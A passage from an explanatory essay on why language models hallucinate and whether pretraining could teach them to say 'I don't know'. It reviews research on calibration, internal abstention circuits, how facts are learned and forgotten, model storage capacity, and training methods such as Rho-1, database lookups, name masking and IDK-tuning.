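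The model's average loss on such a question is 4.21. A model that gave "I don't know" a probability of 0.99 would give a wrong date about 1% of the time, but its average loss would be 6.31. Pretraining would therefore push the more honest model back toward guessing. The text also teaches the model to say "I don't know" 40% of the time about birthdays it has learned, as happened with the randomly placed labels in Kang's experiment.

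Abstentions in real text are less random, so a base model can learn to abstain more often about obscure people. But it learns this from how often writers don't know, which is only a rough guide to what the model itself has retained. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues conclude that removing errors from the corpus and adding abstentions would not prevent most hallucinations.

Kalai and colleagues do not think that hallucination is inevitable for every language model. A program could avoid it entirely by looking up a fixed set of questions in a database, using a calculator for arithmetic and saying "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem requires only that such a program have a large δ, meaning that it would model ordinary text poorly. They also write in OpenAI's company post that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain when they are uncertain. Training after pretraining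 no longer has to match the text, so it can teach a model to abstain where a human writer would have given a date, although common ways of scoring models reward guessing instead.

### How much depends on the assumptions

In a talk, Vempala called his 2025 work with Kalai and colleagues "entirely theoretical". The proofs assume that the training text contains no errors and that users' questions follow the same distribution as those in the text. The birthday theorem also assumes that each fact is written in only one way and that no pattern helps predict the answers. Kalai and colleagues expect real models to make more errors when the text contains mistakes, when facts have several wordings, or when users' questions differ from those in the text. But if the answers have a pattern, the theorem's bound may be too high.

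Kalai and Vempala acknowledged this in an earlier version of the theory, which had no questions or abstentions. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) notes that its assumptions may fail for facts with a mild systematic component. It also says that real documents each contain several facts, and that this might make models less likely to hallucinate, in which case the bounds would not apply.

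*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct criticism of the earlier theory. That theory treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. Since false statements vastly outnumber true ones, it implies that a model has almost no chance of saying anything both new and true. But a chemist can tell that some untested compounds are more promising than others. The paper therefore adds a set of plausible candidates between the known facts and the arbitrary statements. If each candidate has an even chance of being true, a model that proposes them should make one discovery for every false statement.

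They tested this by training models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and DNA changes with given effects, using test answers that became known only after the models' training data ended. Training sets with more facts seen only once led to more correct new answers. This limits how well the theory applies to science, but it has little effect on the birthday case, because a model can't work out a botanist's birthday by reasoning about botanists. It does show a drawback of teaching a model to abstain on everything it hasn't seen, since some of those questions are worth a guess.

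Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that a model that generates statements outside its training text will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. Their result relies on the assumptions of the earlier theory, in which a statement is true if the source of the training text could produce it. One version of the earlier bound weakened as the corpus grew, but Das and Srivastava show that more data alone cannot solve the problem if the model keeps producing new statements. A model can still avoid hallucinating by abstaining, as long as "I don't know" counts as one of the statements in the text.

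*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) provides some experimental support for the link between rare facts and errors. Miao and Kearns trained very simple models, which choose each item based on the one before it, on 10,000 film records containing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of records that appeared only once (the singleton rate) rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records the models produced rose from about zero to about 50%. That is lower than the singleton rate, which is consistent with the theory because miscalibration rose too.

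The researchers then fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies and deliberately worsened their calibration by repeating some of the examples. When they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of T5-Small's training, hallucination fell by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions leveled off, while it kept improving in the run without repetition. With GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current assistants, late repetition increased hallucination, and only early repetition reduced it, by 8–10%.

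These results fit the theory's prediction that worse calibration can mean fewer errors, but they don't test it in pretraining. They also aren't fully independent. Miao and Kearns thank Kalai and Vempala for discussions, and the article's two listed reviewers have the same initials and employers as Kalai and Vempala.

### How well base models' probabilities match their accuracy

The theory predicts that base models are calibrated, and the evidence mostly supports this. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions, which show that the pretrained model's probabilities for A, B, C and D matched how often each was right. After reinforcement learning, the probabilities matched less well.

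Open questions are harder to check because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled fifty answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. If the most common date for Marwood's birthday turned up three times in fifty, the model's confidence would be 6%. A model is calibrated on this measure if, among the questions where its confidence is 70%, the most common answer is right 70% of the time.

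They ran over 650 of these evaluations on models with between half a billion and 72 billion weights, using trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of math problems. When base models answered in a word or a sentence, nearly all were well calibrated, including the smallest. Larger models answered more questions correctly, but their confidence matched their accuracy no better.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this much as Kalai and colleagues explain a small δ. If a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%, it could reduce its loss by making its most likely answer a little less likely in those cases. To do this, it needs some information, before it writes the first word, about how its answers will be distributed. The researchers proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no such improvement is left to make. The claim that pretraining makes these improvements rests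 on weaker theoretical results and on experiments.

One experiment added a small set of trainable weights to Qwen2.5 base models and trained those weights to predict the distribution of each model's answers from the question alone. The models for which this worked best were also the best calibrated. This is evidence that a base model has some information about its likely answers before it starts to write. However, extracting that information took extra training, and the added weights predicted the model's answers rather than whether they would be correct.

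The pattern does not hold in two situations. Models trained further to act as assistants were often overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the base model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a version also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, so the theory predicts this difference. Reasoning at length before answering also worsened calibration, even in base models. On school mathematics problems, the base models' most common answer was almost always right, but it made up a much smaller share of the fifty samples than its accuracy warranted.

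Good calibration does not guarantee that a model can separate what it knows from what it doesn't. A model that is 40% confident in every answer would be perfectly calibrated if it got 40% of them right. Calibration also doesn't make uncertainty visible to someone who asks a question once, because they see a single answer, stated as firmly as any other. The uncertainty shows up only across many samples, or in probabilities that the user never sees. A separate program could sample repeatedly and withhold answers below a chosen confidence, but then the program, not the model, would decide when to abstain.

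### Signals inside the model

A model may also have internal activity that distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar questions. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes such a mechanism in Anthropic's assistant, Claude. A circuit that leads to refusing or saying "I don't know" is active by default, and features for known entities switch it off when Claude recognizes the subject of a question. The researchers suggest that many hallucinations happen when the circuit switches off by mistake. For example, if Claude recognized Marwood's name but had never retained her birthday, it might still supply a date.

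Claude has had a lot of training since its pretraining, so we can't infer from this what a base model contains. Recognizing names helps predict text, so pretraining probably produces much of that ability. Refusing by default would be strange in a model of ordinary web pages, so it more likely comes from later training.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the decision to answer or abstain in ten openly available models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Just before a model began its reply, they took the highest score of any token that could open an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest score of any token that could open an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive difference means the model leans toward answering. The sign of this difference matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

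In pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, this margin was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. So the models had information about which questions they should decline. Yet the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

The researchers then looked for the parts of each model that affected the margin. They attached an adjustable gate to every attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, and to every feed-forward block. They trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, first while pushing all of them to open and then while pushing all of them to close. Parts whose gates stayed shut despite the push to open promoted abstention, and parts whose gates stayed open despite the push to close promoted answering.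 Only about 5% of the parts in a typical model did either. Those in earlier layers tended to build up a preference for answering, and those in later layers pushed toward abstention, often too weakly to reverse that preference.

A small classifier trained on the activity of these parts made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did, and wrongly abstained much less often. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models have the relevant information but do not act on it.

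That conclusion is less relevant to Marwood's birthday than it seems. All ten models had been trained to follow instructions after pretraining, so the circuit may come from that later training. Also, no model could answer the test questions, because those in one set have no definitive answer and the text supplied with the other two sets lacks the information needed. A model could do well on all three sets without being able to tell which birthdays it had learned.

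### Getting a base model to abstain by prompting

Sometimes a prompt is enough to make a base model abstain. The base version of Meta's Llama 3 predicted Sergei Ivanov when asked who will be president of Russia in 2080, while the version trained to follow instructions answered that it didn't know. But when the prompt led the base model to treat the text as the output of a system that does not hallucinate, it also answered "I don't know" about 2080, though some samples still contained a name. With the same prompt, it could still name the president in 2018.

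The base model had evidently learned enough to abstain here. By default, nothing led it to do so, because it was continuing a document and many documents make predictions. The prompt changed the kind of document it was continuing. Llama 3 could also estimate the present date fairly well. When asked to predict when its training had finished, it gave 30 June 2022, although the cutoff for the assistant version was in 2023.

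But nobody knows who will be president in 2080, so the model can abstain if it knows that the date is far in the future, even if it knows nothing about its own memory. A stronger test would use the same prompt to ask for the birthdays of a hundred minor botanists, some of whom the model had learned about, and check whether it abstained only on the others.

The fine-tuning experiments of Kang and of Gekhman come closer to such a test. Models trained on labels matched to their knowledge also abstained selectively on questions about other facts, and a few thousand labels could hardly have taught them which of those facts they knew. More likely, pretraining had already left a usable signal of familiarity, and fine-tuning taught the models to say "I don't know" when that signal was weak. Pretraining text cannot reliably teach that connection, because people write "I don't know" when they lack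 the knowledge themselves, whether or not the model has it.

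## Why no one can say in advance which facts a model will know

People who post on forums don't know what a language model will remember, but a developer could write extra training text that answers the questions the finished model can answer and gives "I don't know" for the rest. To write it, the developer would have to forecast what the model will learn from the other documents in the corpus. Having those documents would help, because the developer could count every mention of a fact such as Ines Marwood's birthday. But after the same number of mentions, one model can remember the birthday while another retains almost nothing.

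### How a fact enters the weights and fades

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) continued the pretraining of partly trained copies of OLMo, a model whose training data is public, with new facts mixed in. The facts came from 120 passages that GPT-4 wrote about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, so OLMo could not have seen them before. Forty of the passages appeared ten times each in identical wording, 100 training steps apart. Another forty appeared ten times in different paraphrases, and the last forty appeared once. After every step, the researchers measured the probability OLMo gave to the right ending of sentences about these facts.

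The probability jumped within a few steps of each exposure and then drifted back down. Part of each gain remained, so the gains built up over the ten repetitions. Once the exposures stopped, the log of the probability fell by a roughly equal amount each time the number of steps since the peak grew tenfold. For identical passages in the larger OLMo model, with 7 billion weights, that amount was about a quarter of the original gain, so about a quarter was lost between 100 and 1,000 steps after the peak, and another quarter would be lost between 1,000 and 10,000.

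If this decline continues, the gain eventually reaches zero. Chang and colleagues infer a "learnability threshold", an interval between a fact's appearances beyond which the model loses each gain before the next one arrives, however long training lasts. The table gives their estimates for a 7-billion-weight model partway through pretraining, tested on sentences copied from the passages. The batch size is the number of text sequences the model processes before each update.

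| How the fact appeared | Batch size | Share of the gain lost per tenfold increase in steps | Tokens until the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical wording | 2,048 | 0.25 | 105 billion |
| Paraphrases | 2,048 | 0.21 | 234 billion |
| Identical wording | 128 | 0.31 | 2.8 billion |
| Paraphrases | 128 | 0.31 | 2.8 billion |

Suppose a corpus of 5 trillion tokens mentions Marwood's birthday at even intervals and in the same words. To learn it with the large batch, a model would need the mentions to be less than 105 billion tokens apart, which takes about 48 mentions. With the small batch, it would need nearly 1,800. If the number of mentions falls between those numbers, a model could learn the birthday with the large batch but never learn it from the same corpus with the small one.

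These thresholds are rough. The researchers followed the large-batch model for only about 6 billion tokens after the last exposure, so the 105 billion figure is an extrapolation far beyond their data. They also measured probabilities without checking whether the model could answer a question, and they warn that the real threshold probably varies with the type of fact. The advantage of paraphrases is uncertain too. When the test sentences were paraphrases, the estimates were 95 billion tokens for identical passages and 87 billion for paraphrased ones.

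Model size also matters, because each exposure raised the probability more in the 7-billion-weight model than in the 1-billion-weight one. A forecast made for one would therefore be wrong for the other. More pretraining did not make the models learn faster from each exposure. Forgetting did slow late in the run for identical passages. Developers lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, as training goes on, and Chang and colleagues attribute the slower forgetting to this. When they held the rate constant, the later models forgot just as fast as the earlier ones. A fact's place in the file therefore affects whether the model ends up knowing it, and a fact near the end also has less time to fade.

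### A plateau before facts, and hallucinations with them

Whether a model learns one person's birthdate can also depend on how many other people the corpus describes. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with a birthdate, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and home city. The wording of the biographies kept changing, so a model could do well only by learning the facts.

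The models first learned how common each answer was overall, such as how many people attended each university. They then stopped improving for a long time, performing no better than if they had predicted answers from those frequencies alone. Finally, they began to learn which university each person had attended. The length of the plateau was almost proportional to the number of people in the data.

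During the plateau, the models developed the attention patterns that carry information from a person's name to the position just before the answer. To test whether this caused the delay, the researchers trained a new model with the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau, and the new model had no plateau. Describing some people much more often than others also shortened the plateau, but the models then learned facts about the rest more slowly. Adding a million obscure biographies to a corpus, or removing them, may therefore change when a model learns facts about everyone else.

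Hallucinations appeared at the end of the plateau, when the model began to learn facts about the people in its training data. Until then, when asked about someone absent from that data, it spread its probability over the possible answers according to how common each was, which was the best it could do. Once it began learning facts about individuals, it also began giving confident wrong answers about people it had never seen. It was still less confident about them than about people it had trained on, so its confidence remained a partial sign of whether a person was unfamiliar.

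This confidence about unfamiliar people looks inconsistent with the finding that real base models are mostly well calibrated. One likely reason for the difference is that these models trained on a fixed set of people, so confidence about a stranger never raised their training loss. Ordinary web text keeps introducing new names, and a model that guessed confidently about each one would have a higher loss. Zucchet and colleagues trained models with about 44 million weights on nothing but biographies, and they can only speculate that learning from natural text has similar plateaus.

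"I don't know" labels written in advance become useful when the model starts to guess confidently about unfamiliar people, but that is also when it starts to learn facts that make some of those labels wrong.

### How many facts fit in a model

A model cannot retain everything if its corpus holds more facts than its weights can store. We can measure both the facts and the storage capacity in bits. Specifying one of two equally likely possibilities takes one bit, and specifying one of n takes log₂ n bits. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) gave each invented person one of 67,200 possible birthdates, so each birthdate takes about 16 bits. Apart from the name, a person's details take about 48 bits in total.

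They trained models of many sizes on such biographies and calculated the fewest bits a model would need to predict the details as accurately as it did. The result was about 2 bits per parameter, or model weight. A model with a billion parameters can therefore hold about 2 billion bits. If each fact takes 50 bits, that is at most about 40 million facts.

The models reached this limit only after about 1,000 exposures to each fact. With 100 exposures they stored about 1 bit per parameter, which halves the ceiling to 20 million. When seven eighths of the training tokens were useless, the capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a further factor of 20, which leaves about one million of our 50-bit facts. A special marker in front of the useful text reduced this loss to a factor of two. A source's name can have a similar effect, so a model might learn the same sentence about Marwood better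 if the file named an encyclopedia as the source.

Newer estimates of capacity vary widely. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of models on random data, which can only be memorized, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits in a similar experiment with random labels. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) looks for the smallest model that can memorize a set of facts completely. Its estimates range from 0.72 to about 2.2 bits, and are at least 2 for sets of 1,560 facts or more.

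| Estimate | Bits per parameter | 50-bit facts per billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 40 million |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | 1 | 20 million |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures among mostly useless text | 0.05 | 1 million |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 72 million |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | about 0.8 | 16 million |
| *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* | 0.72–2.2 | 14–44 million |

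The experiments define memorization differently and use different data, so their estimates can differ without any of them being wrong. All of them use models trained to do little except memorize. A model trained on real text must also store grammar, reasoning skills and much else. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that this structured knowledge crowds out arbitrary facts, leaving them a capacity orders of magnitude smaller than the parameter count. Forty million is therefore best treated as a generous upper limit for a model with a billion parameters.

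Knowing how many facts a model can store doesn't tell us which ones it will learn. A small change in the corpus can abruptly change which facts those are. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers mixed random facts with a more structured source of text. Changing the proportions changed how much the model could reduce its loss by using capacity for each source, and at certain proportions the best allocation suddenly shifted from one source to the other.

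Training on too many facts can also leave a model knowing fewer of them than it has room for. Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026), in *Cram Less to Fit More*, propose pruning the training data to prevent this. In a talk on the work, Talwar said that accuracy falls below the capacity limit whenever the data hold more information than the model can store, and falls further when some facts are much more common than others. Their method uses the training loss to select data with fewer facts and more even frequencies. If this works at scale, part of the forecast would be easy, because a model will not know an arbitrary fact that its developers removed from every document. But selecting the data this way already requires measuring a model's loss.

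### How well frequency predicts knowledge

Models generally know common facts better than rare ones, and larger models know more rare facts. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined these two patterns in one formula. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from broad fields with millions of publications to narrow ones with fewer than fifty. An automated system searched for each reference and scored how well its title, authors, year and other details matched a real publication. For the 16 models in their main analysis, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, they fitted:

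quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The constants α, β and γ are fitted to the data. In a simpler straight-line fit, ten times as many publications raised quality by about 0.08, while ten times as many parameters raised it by about 0.22 within Meta's Llama family.

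The formula explains 60% of the variation across the four families of models, and 74–94% within a single family. This is a good fit for such a simple formula, but the formula predicts the average quality of ten references, which is easier than predicting whether a model knows one particular fact. The models were also free to generate any references, so the test favored the ones they could reproduce most reliably. S counts publications about a topic, which is only a rough measure of how often any single reference appears in the training text.

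Counting how often each fact appears in the actual corpus measures frequency better, but it still leaves uncertain whether a model will know the rare facts. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) compares models of different designs and sizes that all trained on the same text. Most did about equally well on frequent facts but differed notably on infrequent ones. The counts were the same for every model, so they could not have predicted those differences.

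*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from what it knows. Li asked 93 open models up to 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of model size, and a straight line explained 91% of the variation. Li describes each model as having a cutoff, memorizing facts above a certain frequency and missing rarer ones.

A developer can't simply look up a fact's frequency and write the right label, because the cutoff is less sharp than Li's questions make it look. Li dropped any question that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one missed, reasoning that such questions are probably ambiguous. Some of them may instead have been about facts that the weaker model happened to learn and the stronger one didn't. Li also noticed that frontier models can recognize one researcher and not another with a similar citation count.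 They recognized researchers whose work had a broad impact more often than those whose citations were spread over many incremental papers.

The most direct way to improve a forecast is to look at the model itself. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, cites a 2023 finding that a partly trained copy of a model is better than a smaller model at predicting what the fully trained model will memorize. A developer who relies on a partly trained copy has to start training before writing the labels.

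### Judging Pythia by its training data

Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, measured how often a model knows facts that its training text definitely contains. They tested a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters, trained on 207 billion tokens of public data, using questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA.

For each question, the researchers searched the training data for documents that contained both the answer and the question's key names. They used another model, Llama 3.1 8B, to check whether any of up to 100 of these documents contained enough information to answer the question. If none did, they searched for the ten passages closest in meaning to the question and used Llama to check those too. They counted a question as answerable if either search found a suitable document. The final test had 10,672 answerable questions and 594 unanswerable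 ones. Llama's judgments matched those of human judges 82.8% of the time, so some of these labels are wrong. A fact could also be in the data without appearing among the ten closest passages.

The researchers then told Pythia to answer each question or reply that it didn't know. It correctly answered only 31.3% of the answerable questions. The published scores imply that it declined only about 2% of all the questions. It assigned nearly the same probabilities to its answers for answerable and unanswerable questions, so a simple probability cutoff would not have separated the two.

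Fine-tuning Pythia to answer the answerable questions and decline the others raised the share of answerable questions it got right to 40.3%. Two more elaborate training methods reached about 41%. Kusuma and colleagues reached 54.9% with a system that searches the training data before it replies and abstains if it finds nothing relevant, but this system no longer relies on what the model remembers.

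Their definition of knowledge differs from the one used here. They count a fact as within Pythia's knowledge if the training data contain it, and treat a wrong answer as a failure to express it. They therefore criticize Cheng and colleagues' earlier rule, which classes a question as unanswerable unless the model gets it right every time. They found the answer in the training data for 94.7% of the questions that this rule classed as unanswerable. The rule is strict, since it rejects even a question that the model gets right nine times in ten. But if a fact is in Pythia's training data and Pythia cannot produce it, "I don't know" is still the best reply it can give.

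The results therefore suggest that a fact's presence in the corpus is a poor guide to whether the model will know it. But the 31.3% figure probably understates Pythia's knowledge, because an answer counted only if it exactly matched an accepted one, and Pythia is a base model that follows instructions badly. Even when the researchers gave their own system a training document containing the answer to each answerable question, its combined score for precision and recall was only 68.3%. Some of the failures must come from trouble reading or wording the answer rather than from forgetting it.

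### The cost of writing the labels first

The lowest achievable share of wrong labels depends on how well the writer can forecast what the model will know. Let r be the chance, on the best forecast available, that the model will know the answer to a question. If the writer gives the answer, the label is wrong with probability 1 − r, and if the writer puts "I don't know", it is wrong with probability r. The better choice is wrong with probability min(r, 1 − r), so the lowest achievable share of wrong labels is the average of this probability over all the questions.

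Suppose a developer writes labels for a million questions, and the forecasts fall into three groups:

| Share of questions | r | Better label | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.95 | The answer | 30,000 |
| 20% | 0.5 | Either | 100,000 |
| 20% | 0.05 | "I don't know" | 10,000 |

The total is 140,000 wrong labels, or 14%. The shares in this example are invented. Most of the errors come from the middle group, which contains only a fifth of the questions, because the forecast there is no better than a coin toss. If better research let the developer split that group into one half with r = 0.9 and another with r = 0.1, the total would fall to 6%. If the developer gave the answer to every question, 32% of the labels would be wrong.

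In the Pythia study, r is about 0.31 if a developer knows only that the training data contain the answer to a trivia question, and if Pythia's score measures its knowledge. If the developer gives all these questions the same label, the best choice is "I don't know", which is wrong for 31% of them. Counting how often each answer appears in the training data would lower this error rate, but nobody has shown by how much for individual facts.

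Besides being wrong for some people, the labels in the middle group are unrelated to what the model knows, like the randomly placed labels in Kang's experiment. If they are all "I don't know", the model learns to decline questions about moderately obscure people, including those whose birthdays it has learned.

### When the forecast is easy

For some questions, r is so close to zero that "I don't know" is almost always the right label. No model can recall the birthday of a person the writer has just invented, or what a private citizen ate last Tuesday if nobody recorded it. The label also works for events after the end of the training data, unless someone reuses the text to train a later model. For example, "I don't know who won the 2028 US presidential election" is a good target for a model whose data end in 2026, but a bad one for a model trained in 2029 on a corpus that still includes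 that sentence.

A developer could therefore fill a corpus with correct examples of abstention, but the wording of a question alone often shows that nobody could answer it, as with the question about Russia's president in 2080. A model that learned to rely on such signs would still guess when asked for Marwood's birthday, because that question concerns a public person and a past event. Kusuma and colleagues note that most tests of honesty have the same gap, because they use questions that people could not answer either, such as unsolved scientific problems, and leave out simple facts that a model happened not to see.

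Invented people are a better case because a made-up botanist's name looks much like a real one. The model can't tell from the wording that the person is invented, so it has to rely on whether the name is familiar. This could well teach it to abstain about real people it has never encountered. But it would not prepare the model for recognizing Marwood's name but not remembering her birthday, because every name in the examples was unfamiliar.

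## Choosing which facts to take loss on during pretraining

When Wen and colleagues surveyed research on abstention in 2024, they found no studies of it at the pretraining stage. They suggested experiments such as measuring how examples of refusal in the corpus affect a model, introducing simple cases of abstention before harder ones, and adding a term to the loss that encourages a model to abstain when it should. Most of their suggestions concern the later part of pretraining, when a model has learned enough facts for the difference between known and unknown ones to matter.

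Some researchers have tried leaving certain kinds of facts out of training so that the model doesn't learn them. Others keep the text as it is but compute the targets partly from the model's current predictions. This challenges the argument's second premise, because the targets can change with the model even when the text is fixed.

### Skipping tokens because of their loss

Researchers first left text out of the loss for reasons that had little to do with abstention. Loss truncation, which Daniel Kang and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed in 2020 for tasks such as summarization, drops the training examples with the highest loss because many are noisy or contain invented facts. A similar rule for single tokens would also drop many true facts that the model doesn't know. If a developer skipped every token with a loss above 3 (a probability below about 5%), the model would never train on the day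 of Ines Marwood's birthday, where its loss is 3.91.

At the start of pretraining, this rule would leave nothing to train on. A new model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives each one roughly the same probability, so its loss is about 10.8 on every token. Early losses also don't show when the model will learn each fact. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) tracks single tokens in an artificial task where every question has one right answer. Most of the tokens started at nearly the same high loss and ended near zero, but the model learned them at different times.

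Rho-1, a method that Zhenghao Lin, Zhibin Gou and colleagues published in 2024, trains a model on the tokens where its loss is furthest above that of a reference model, which has already trained on cleaner text. If the reference model knows Marwood's birthday and has a loss of 0.1 on "23", the gap is about 3.8 and Rho-1 will probably train on the token. If the reference model doesn't know the birthday either, the gap is close to zero and Rho-1 skips the token. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, cite Rho-1 as evidence that some tokens don't help pretraining and that concentrating on informative ones produces better models. But the skipped tokens have no target, so the model doesn't learn to say "I don't know" in their place.

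*Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) points out that methods of this kind overlook the fact that the model still uses skipped tokens as context. Suppose a developer masks Marwood's birthday or leaves it out of the loss, but the next paragraph mentions that she turned forty in 1971. The model takes loss on that sentence and may learn her year of birth from it.

### Keeping facts in a database

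Zhao and colleagues choose which facts to mask based on the type of fact. They call their system a Large Memory Language Model, or a Limited Memory Language Model in a later version of the paper. The model learns general knowledge and language from the text as usual but looks up specific facts, such as dates and names, in a database.

To build the database, the researchers had GPT-4o mark up 1,000 documents with lookups, then trained a smaller model on the filtered results to mark up the rest. The corpus of about three billion tokens of Wikipedia produced 54.6 million entries. Each entry has an entity, a relation and a value, which for Marwood's birthday would be "Ines Marwood", "birth date" and "23 May 1931".

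In the marked-up text, a lookup appears just before the fact, with a query for Marwood's birth date and the value the database returns. The original sentence then continues. The loss includes the query but not the returned value. This trains the model to query the database for the date and use the result, without training it to produce the date from memory. When the finished model writes a query, software finds the closest database entry and inserts its value into the text.

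Zhao and colleagues trained models with 124 to 382 million weights from scratch, each alongside an ordinary model of the same design. They scored the models on biographies using FactScore, which is roughly the percentage of claims that a trusted source supports. They also had the models complete short factual statements and counted an answer as correct if the right word was among the first five the model produced.

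| Model | FactScore on biographies | Statements completed correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining, 382 million weights | 14.0 | 52.0 |
| Trained with lookups, 382 million weights | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| The same model with the database switched off | 12.8 | 38.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained by Meta on much more text | 34.0 | 60.5 |

The small model with a database came close to Llama 2 7B, which has about 18 times as many weights. It also did about as well as its ordinary counterpart on five tests of language understanding, so masking the facts did not obviously harm its other skills. Deleting database entries made a model forget those facts immediately, which is useful when someone asks a developer to remove personal information.

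The lookups add tokens, so training and running the model both take more compute. Errors in the database or in the matching can also put a wrong value into the text. The method covers only facts that can be written as an entity, a relation and a value, and Zhao and colleagues have tested it only at a small scale.

With the database switched off, the masked model completed 38.5% of statements correctly, against 52.0% for the ordinary model, so it had learned less. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some factual knowledge remains in its weights. But masking hadn't made the model more reluctant to answer. On biographies it scored 12.8, so most of its claims were unsupported.

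With the database on, abstention could be easy, because software can check whether an entry exists. If no entry resembles a query for Marwood's birth date, the system could reply that it doesn't know. The database's contents would then determine when the system abstains, instead of the model's knowledge boundary, and nobody would need to measure what the weights contain.

### Removing names before training

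Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, change the training text and leave the loss as it is. Before training, a program replaces the names of people, places and other entities with placeholders such as PERSON184. A name keeps the same placeholder throughout a document, so the model can follow a story about one person, but nothing connects that person to other documents. When someone uses the finished model, software makes the same replacements in the prompt and restores the names in the reply.

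The researchers trained pairs of models with 135 million to 3 billion weights, one on the original text and the other on the version without names. They then fine-tuned both on each test's training questions. The models trained without names could recall almost nothing. On LAMA, a set of simple factual statements with a missing word, the largest one got 3.8% right, against 40.3% for the ordinary model. But when the prompt included a relevant text, the model trained without names did slightly better, with 49.8% against 46.8%.

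The program missed 10–13% of the names, and the researchers deliberately left numbers and dates in place. Marwood's entry would therefore become something like "The botanist PERSON12 was born on 23 May 1931", with full loss on the date. The model can't connect the date to her, but it still learns to supply a date after "was born on". This kind of training therefore doesn't remove the habit of guessing, which was the concern in the original argument.

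Cohen and colleagues do report that the models without names abstained better. When the models had to answer from search results on Natural Questions, a set of real questions to Google, the model without names abstained on 19% of questions and the ordinary one on 11%. The model without names also scored higher, 44.9 against 35.7. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned each model, tested it on further questions, replaced its wrong answers with "I don't know the answer", and fine-tuned it again. When they then gave an answer, the models without names were right 73.6% of the time, averaged over five pairs of models, compared with 52.7% for the ordinary models.

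The "I don't know" targets in that experiment came from testing the models after pretraining. The test also seems to have supplied the facts, because the models without names answered 22.8% of all the questions correctly, although none of them had got more than 3.9% right from memory. They had probably become better at noticing when a passage lacks the answer, which doesn't require knowing the limits of their own memory.

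### Making a model's ignorance predictable

Leaving out facts does help with the argument's third premise, that nobody can predict accurately what a model will know. If a developer keeps a model from learning almost any facts about named people and places, "I don't know" is nearly always the right target for questions it must answer from memory. Judging by the LAMA results, that label would be wrong for about 4% of such questions with the largest knowledgeless model, and for about 40% with the ordinary one. However, the knowledgeless model needs a document for almost every fact.

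A developer could apply the same idea to a small part of the corpus. For example, they could mask the birthdays of several thousand people in every document that gives them, leave the rest of each biography in the loss, and add questions about those birthdays with the answer "I don't know". Unlike questions about invented people, these questions would prepare the model for cases where it recognizes a name but doesn't remember the birthday.

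No one seems to have published a test of this. The model would still learn some birthdays from other sentences, as in the example of Marwood turning forty. It might also memorize which names go with "I don't know". Even if the method worked, the developer would have to keep the model from learning one true fact for every example, in the hope that the model would also learn to recognize the facts it had failed to learn by accident.

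### Computing the target from the model's prediction

A developer can avoid this sacrifice by making the loss depend on whether the model currently predicts the right token. *I Don't Know* (Cohen, Dobler and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method of this kind called IDK-tuning, which adds an "I don't know" (IDK) token to the vocabulary of existing models and continues training them on ordinary web text, books and articles.

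Ordinary training puts the whole target on the token that comes next in the text. IDK-tuning moves a share of it, λ, to the IDK token:

λ = Π × (1 − p_right / p_max)

Here p_right is the probability the model gives to the right token, p_max is the highest probability it gives to any token, and Π is a cap, which the researchers set at 0.5. The loss is then:

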